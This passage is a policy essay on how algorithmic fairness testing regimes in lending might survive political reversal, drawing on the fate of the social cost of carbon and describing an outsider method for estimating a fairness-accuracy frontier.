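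Deciding not to measure a problem also takes a side, because it favours people who believe the problem is rare over people who believe it is common. "Erasing data won't erase discrimination," Kotagal said when the commission voted to end the reports. "It will make it harder to prove."

Norms and measurements are therefore only partly distinct. An official adverse impact ratio with a threshold of 0.80 comes close to being a norm, because it defines which gap matters and how large that gap may be. A government that requires only the underlying records commits itself to much less. A file of applications, decisions and repayments is as useful for checking a model's accuracy as for calculating an approval gap, although adding race to the file is the contentious step.

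### A claim that both camps could accept

The narrowest version of the claim is that firms should keep ordinary records of their decisions long enough for an investigator with specific evidence of intentional discrimination to compare how they treated different groups. A lender would keep its applications, decisions and the version of the model it used. Nobody would record or estimate race for this purpose until an investigation began.

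The most capable opponents of disparate impact have already accepted most of this. The Office of Legal Counsel would still let disparities help "to smoke out intentional discrimination", as quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026). Morenoff agrees, and would let the EEOC demand racial data in an investigation if other evidence justified it. Supporters of disparate impact could accept the claim as a minimum, because private lawsuits depend on the same records.

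Morenoff would still reject any wider version in which firms recorded race in advance, even if they locked the data away. Some businesses would object to the cost of storing old models. Supporters of routine testing would resist most strongly if anyone offered them this as a settlement, because it leaves nobody looking for unintended disparities. The invented lender would keep perfect records, but nobody would calculate its ratio of 0.75, because a debt rule that predicts default gives an investigator no reason to suspect intent.

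## Which design choices would help an evaluation regime last?

Political scientists have studied why some laws outlive the governments that passed them, but mostly for benefits, spending and economic reforms rather than mandatory tests. Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) summarises research that supports Levinson and Sachs's point that laws create their own defenders, and adds that the public often comes to accept a law as permanent.

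Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk*, followed reforms in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies and airline deregulation after they became law. He argues that reforms last when they break up the old network of agencies and interest groups and change the surrounding politics. When Congress deregulated airlines, it abolished the board that had set fares and routes, so nobody was left to set them again. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes but left in place the committees and lobbyists that had produced them, and new loopholes followed. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, notes that Patashnik chose reforms that served the general public and had no powerful groups behind them, and most required testing also fits that description.

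Testing also has trouble winning defenders. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Johnson was confident older Americans would mobilise to protect Medicare, their new health insurance. People on Medicare know that they have it, but an applicant who gets a loan because the lender switched to a fairer model never learns that this was the reason. The organised beneficiaries of lending tests are mainly civil rights groups, compliance staff and companies such as BLDS and SolasAI.

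Laws may also last because people lose interest in changing them. *How long do policy changes matter*, a study mainly of US state referendums, found no evidence that policies create their own support over time. Its data fit a simpler explanation, that interest in a subject peaks around the vote and then fades. If that holds for testing, a duty is safer when few people know about it. A successful reversal would also tend to last, because few people would try to undo it.

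Stuart Kasdin has studied federal programmes statistically. According to the Niskanen Center, a think tank that interviewed him, he found that programmes survive better when they work through the tax code or entitlements, while health and social welfare programmes survive less well. One likely reason is that tax breaks and entitlements usually continue until Congress votes to end them, whereas many other programmes need new funding every year.

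### The social cost of carbon

The closest precedent for reversing a metric is the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Federal agencies used it to weigh the benefits of climate rules against their costs. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) traces its use by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to a 2008 court ruling on fuel efficiency. In 2009, the Obama administration set up a working group to give every agency the same figures. The official value then changed with each administration.

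| Year | Value per tonne | Damage counted | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $50 | Worldwide | 2.5 per cent |
| 2019 | $1 to $8 | United States only | 7 to 3 per cent |
| 2021 | $89 | Worldwide | 2.5 per cent |
| 2023 | $140 to $380 | Worldwide | 2.5 to 1.5 per cent |
| 2025 | No official value | | |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because they use the dollars of different years. All but the 2019 range are for emissions in 2030.

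Much of the change came from the discount rate, which converts future damage into today's money. Damage of $1,000 in a hundred years counts as $138 today at 2 per cent, $52 at 3 per cent and just over $1 at 7 per cent. The first Trump administration used the higher rates and left out damage abroad. Both choices had respectable defenders, and together they removed most of the estimated value.

Resources for the Future's *Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis* gives the example of a state agency that can buy equipment for $400 that emits two tonnes, for $500 that emits one tonne, or for $800 that emits nothing. With carbon priced at $190 a tonne, EPA's central estimate from 2023, the total costs are $780, $690 and $800, so the middle option is the best choice. At $8 a tonne the cheapest equipment is best, and at $380 the cleanest is, so an analyst could have used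 an official figure to justify any of the three purchases.

President Trump disbanded the working group again on 20 January 2025. That May, the White House's acting regulatory chief told agencies that the occasions for putting a dollar value on emissions would be "few to none" (Clark, 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*). The guidance revoked the $190 figure, according to *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025). In June, EPA proposed to repeal limits on power plant emissions without pricing the extra climate damage (Chemnick, 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*).

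EPA withdrew the norm next. According to its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), on 12 February 2026 the agency rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and with it every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles.

Clark's stated reason was that the estimates were too uncertain and would mislead the public. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped develop the metric, replied in a report by Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. But an economist who worked on the Biden administration's estimates partly agreed with Clark in a piece for Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone* called the metric "a fragile foundation for policy", because a modeller can get almost any number by swapping one reasonable assumption for another. It still rejected the Trump administration's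 conclusion, because damage that nobody can price may still be enormous.

A more robust metric might not have survived either. The administration later rejected the case for regulating vehicle emissions at all, so it had reasons to drop the metric regardless of its quality. But the episode does show fairly well which parts outlasted the federal decision, and several of the design choices below draw on that evidence.

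### Putting the duty in statute

Clark told agencies to keep only the greenhouse gas analysis "plainly required" by their governing statutes, and to do the minimum that would satisfy them. No statute clearly required a dollar value, and Clark noted that no Supreme Court decision did either. If an appeals court had required one, the agency was to ask the Justice Department how it might avoid following that ruling more widely.

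A statute protects a test better if it specifies what must be produced. An agency required only to "consider" disparities might comply by writing a paragraph in a report. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, by contrast, requires lenders to record each applicant's race, and officials who dislike that rule cannot lawfully ask for less.

A statutory duty is weaker if an official has to act before it applies. The Clean Air Act did not change in February 2026, but EPA's vehicle standards depended on the agency's own finding of danger, which it could withdraw. Colorado's insurance law has a similar gap, because insurers do not have to run the state's test until the Division of Insurance writes one. A legislature could close the gap by naming a published method that applies if the regulator has adopted nothing by a certain date. That method might suit some firms badly, but it would give the regulator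 and the industry a reason to finish the regulator's own.

Statutes are harder to pass and correct than rules. Had Congress written $50 a tonne into law in 2010, agencies would have had to keep using it as the science changed. It makes more sense to put the duty and the required data in the statute and leave the formula to a regulation. Even then, the legislature can repeal the duty once a majority no longer supports it, as Colorado did with its 2024 AI Act before the act took effect.

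### Keeping records apart from the verdict

A law can require a lender to keep records of its applicants, its model's versions and outputs, and later repayments without deciding whether an adverse impact ratio of 0.75 is too low.

Climate policy already separates records from verdicts. Tonnes of emissions are a record, while a dollar value per tonne is closer to a verdict. In his guidance, Clark barred agencies from pricing emissions but accepted that some courts might still make them count the tonnes. A state that has the emissions count can apply its own price per tonne.

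Records also attract defenders who do not care about the verdict. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end most of the federal programme under which companies report their emissions. Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that many businesses asked the agency to keep at least part of the programme. They use the figures to meet foreign legal requirements and to advertise cleaner production. By mid-2026 EPA had postponed the reporting deadline but had not ended the programme. Separating the records from the verdict seems to have made them harder to remove, though EPA still tried to end most of the reporting.

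How long firms must keep the records matters as much as what they keep. Colorado's 2026 act requires three years, which is less than a presidential term, so firms could delete the records from an administration's first year before its successor takes office. ECOA gives borrowers five years to sue, so five years would be a sensible minimum for lenders.

Storage costs money, and old models can be hard to keep working. Detailed files on applicants also attract thieves, and anyone who sues the firm can use them as evidence.

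### Several metrics and a separate threshold

If a regime rests on one number, anyone who discredits the number also discredits the regime. Britain avoided this problem with carbon. In 2009 it stopped basing the value of emissions in its appraisals on estimated damage, partly because the estimates were so uncertain, and began using values consistent with its climate targets. It could change the metric without threatening the policy because the targets were legally binding under the Climate Change Act of 2008 and did not depend on the damage estimates.

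The backup metrics have to measure different things. EPA's 2023 estimates used three discount rates, but they were all versions of the same number and were rejected together. A lender that reported its approval ratio, its calibration for each group and its overall accuracy would be better protected, because an objection to quotas does not apply to the last two.

More metrics also mean more false alarms. If a lender runs five independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5 per cent chance of flagging it, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The lender can also publicise the most flattering of the five results. The rule should therefore specify in advance which result triggers which response.

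Opponents are most likely to attack the threshold, because a required ratio of 0.80 looks more like a quota than a reporting requirement does. If the threshold is in a separate regulation, a government can repeal that regulation and keep the reporting requirement. But regulators may never issue the threshold regulation, as with Colorado's insurance test.

### More than one enforcer

A norm that only one body can enforce, as under the Justice Department's Title VI rules or Colorado's 2024 act, stops mattering when that body stops enforcing it. Disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act have continued after the federal government lost interest in them because private plaintiffs can bring them.

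Private lawsuits can preserve the norm, but they are a poor substitute for pressure from an examiner. As Black and colleagues describe, an examiner can tell a bank to fix a weakness in its testing and pass the matter to enforcement staff if the bank does not. State examiners are a closer substitute where the state licenses the firm. Having several enforcers may also help with companies that one body cannot reach, such as sellers of credit scores, which federal fair lending examinations do not cover.

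The drawback of having several enforcers is that their metrics can be inconsistent. California and the federal government measure the warming effect of different gases over 100 years, while New York uses 20. The shorter period gives methane much more weight, so one gas plant can have two quite different official totals. Iowa and Missouri are suing over New York's reporting rule. Firms that operate nationally can fairly complain when enforcers want different calculations from the same data, and a shared method would address much of that complaint.

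### Holding data and rules outside the agency

Beveridge & Diamond found that California, Colorado, New York, Oregon and Washington had protected their emissions-counting rules from federal changes, generally by adopting the federal text as it stood on a particular date. New Jersey, Maryland and Massachusetts refer to the federal text without a date, so their provisions could become obsolete if EPA repeals it. Similarly, in lending, a state law that defined disparate impact as "whatever Regulation B says" would have lost its definition in July 2026, while one that copied the 2025 wording would have kept it. A state that uses a dated text has to update it from time to time.

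Colorado had protected its emissions rule but not the software the rule relied on. Companies reported through EPA's electronic system, which was out of date for most of them by 2026. The state had to accept late reports and design its own forms, and it had finished only one form by the middle of that year.

To survive a hostile agency, an evaluation regime needs a working copy of its data and tools outside that agency, such as at a state regulator or a university. Mortgage data already meet this requirement because anyone can download them. Full loan files, however, are too sensitive to publish, and each additional copy increases the risk of a leak.

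A cheaper arrangement would leave the files with the lender and deposit only a digital fingerprint elsewhere. This is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A later investigator could use it to confirm that the lender had not edited its records. If the lender had deleted them, the investigator could prove that something was missing but could not recover it from the fingerprint.

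### Paying the auditor

Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the client chooses and pays them, as happens under New York City's hiring law. One alternative is to charge every covered firm a fee, put the money into a fund for audits, and have someone other than the firm choose the auditor. Such fees are not unusual. Oregon, for example, charges industrial sites a fee for its emissions reporting programme and raised it in June 2026.

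An evaluation program with independent funding can still be ended by the officials who run it. The CFPB gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so it does not depend on a yearly vote in Congress, but its own leadership ended its disparate impact examinations. Similarly, a separate fund protects auditors from a hostile legislature's budget cuts, but a political appointee who controls the fund can stop assigning audits. To prevent that, the law would have to make the assignments automatic, for example by a yearly draw.

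Firms would pay more under such a system than if they could choose their own auditors, and the extra cost would be hardest on smaller firms. Auditors with guaranteed work might also become slow or careless. The case for this design relies more on reasoning about incentives than on evidence, since AI audits are too new for anyone to have compared the arrangements properly.

### Publishing the method

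The federal method for pricing carbon is still in use because EPA published it. The agency's 2023 report came with a spreadsheet that converts tonnes of emissions into dollars, and both remain in an online archive. Resources for the Future counts at least 15 states that had used the metric by early 2026, nearly all with federal values. New York, Connecticut, Canada and Germany have adopted the 2023 method in some form. New York, Minnesota, Illinois and Colorado were also applying the metric to their power grids after the first reversal in 2017, according to Inside Climate News' *States Are Using Social Cost of Carbon in Energy Decisions*.

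Outsiders cannot continue a secret test after the agency running it stops. If the National Security Agency dropped its classified test of AI models' hacking ability, for example, no state or university could take it over.

Publication also helps opponents. The Heritage Foundation's *Calculating the "Social Cost of Carbon" with the GIVE Model* examines one of EPA's models and calls the functions that turn warming into damage arbitrary. This is a weak argument for secrecy, since a regime that cannot survive such scrutiny probably should not last. A greater worry is that a firm can tune its model to pass a test if it knows exactly how the test works. For some tests of dangerous abilities, the questions have to stay secret, but officials could still publish how they score the answers.

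Borrowed methods also become outdated. Resources for the Future, whose population and growth projections went into the 2023 estimates, recommends that states adopt those estimates because doing so takes little work. But the federal government has stopped maintaining them, and few states have the staff to build their own. Unless someone else takes over the updates, states will be using 2023's science for years.

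### What an outsider can establish without official access

Suppose examiners have stopped asking questions and a rejected applicant sues. At the third step of a disparate impact case, the applicant has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The direct way to show this is to train an alternative model, but most applicants lack the computing power, expertise and data. Lenders and developers often refuse to share their models or data, calling them trade secrets.

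Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, worked out how to show that a fairer model exists without building it. They describe each model by its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, and by the gap between two groups' average predictions. For every gap there is a lowest loss that a model of a given size can achieve. The curve through those points is called the Pareto frontier. A model on the frontier cannot become fairer without becoming less accurate, but a model some distance from it can. The applicant needs to show that, for the contested model f*, there is another model f of the same size, trained on the same amount of data, such that:

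L(f) ≤ L(f*) and Δ(f) < Δ(f*) − δ

L is the loss, Δ is the gap between groups, and δ is the size of the improvement.

Tracing the frontier for a large model would mean training many large models. Cen and colleagues instead derive a formula for its shape, which lets an outsider work from small ones:

1. Train several small models on a sample of the firm's data, varying how much weight each puts on narrowing the gap.
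2. Plot every model's loss and gap, and draw the curve that runs along the lowest points.
3. Fit the formula to that curve. In simplified form it is loss = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + g(Δ), where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and g is a curve with three more constants.
4. Put in the N and D of the firm's real model, and measure how far that model lies from the predicted frontier.

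A larger model or more data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape, so small models can substitute for large ones. The formula has seven constants, and an outsider could in principle estimate them from seven small models.

If the frontier showed that the invented lender could cut its approval gap from 15 points to 9 at the same loss, the applicant would have evidence that a model like the lender's fairer alternative existed, even without seeing it.

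The evidence for the method is still limited. Cen and colleagues tested it only on artificial data, with 10,000 records and 20 variables, and they varied the size of the model but not the amount of data. They also trained far more than seven models, with three runs at each of 100 weights. The predicted curves matched the results well but not perfectly, and several sets of constants fitted about equally well.

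Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative, because small models will rarely find the best trade-off, so the true frontier should be at least as good as the estimate. But they also suggest that an outsider might draw the fitted curve below all the observed points, which weakens this protection, because a curve drawn too low would show a trade-off that no model could achieve. A lender's expert would certainly raise this problem. Cen and colleagues do not know whether courts would accept such evidence as proof, but they hope it could at least persuade a judge to order more disclosure.

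The outsider needs data to test on, a small sample of the training data, and the values of N and D, but not the firm's model. A court can order the firm to hand these over only in a lawsuit, which requires a law that still recognises the claim. The method therefore makes private enforcement easier but cannot replace that law. Without it, an outsider has only public data. Public mortgage data show approval gaps but not whether a better model was available, and there are no comparable data for car loans.

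The same short list, plus the model's own predictions, would be a good minimum for a record-keeping rule. A firm that kept those five things could delete an old model and still leave enough for someone to judge it later.

### Five regimes and four shocks

The table applies four shocks to five existing or former regimes. In the third shock, a court bars governments from requiring anyone to record or compare results by race, which goes further than any ruling so far. "Observed" marks entries where the shock, or something close to it, has happened. The other entries are inferences from how each law works.

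| Regime | Enforcement stops | Regulation drops the metric | Court bars race-conscious analysis | Legislature repeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lending examinations | Observed: reviews of disparate impact ended in 2025 | Observed: no explicit basis left under ECOA; mortgage claims remain | Inferred: group comparisons end; checks of single files continue | Inferred: fair lending examinations end |
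| Mortgage data disclosure | Observed: data outlived federal interest in disparate impact | Observed: the change to Regulation B had no effect on it | Inferred: race disappears; other loan data stay | Inferred: new data stop; published data remain |
| Colorado's insurance rules | Inferred: records deteriorate, since insurers report only to the state | Observed in part: the test never began; record-keeping continues | Inferred: the planned test becomes impossible; records stay | Inferred: tests and records both go |
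| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Observed: the only enforcer agreed to wait, before the act took effect | Inferred: little change, since the act set no metric | Inferred: the duty to prevent discrimination falls; notices stay | Observed: testing duties went; notices and some records stayed |
| Illinois's frontier audits | Inferred: developers may skip audits unless customers want them | Inferred: little change, since developers choose their own measures | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: required audits end |

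Only seven of the twenty results were observed, one of them only in part, and the Illinois row is entirely inferred because the audits do not begin until 2028. Repeal is the only shock that no design withstands, though data that are already public survive it.

Mortgage disclosure holds up best because a statute specifies the data, lenders collect them, and anyone can keep a copy. It also requires less of lenders than most of the other approaches, because it sets no limit on how large a gap can be. Examinations did far more to make lenders test their models, but the head of an agency can end them without outside approval.

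Congress could make examinations harder to end quietly by requiring them at fixed intervals and making agencies publish how many lenders they examined and what they looked for. Examiners would waste some time on lenders that pose little risk, and an agency determined to do the minimum could still ask easy questions. But its report would show this, so lenders, plaintiffs and state regulators would know within a year that the federal government was no longer examining lenders seriously.
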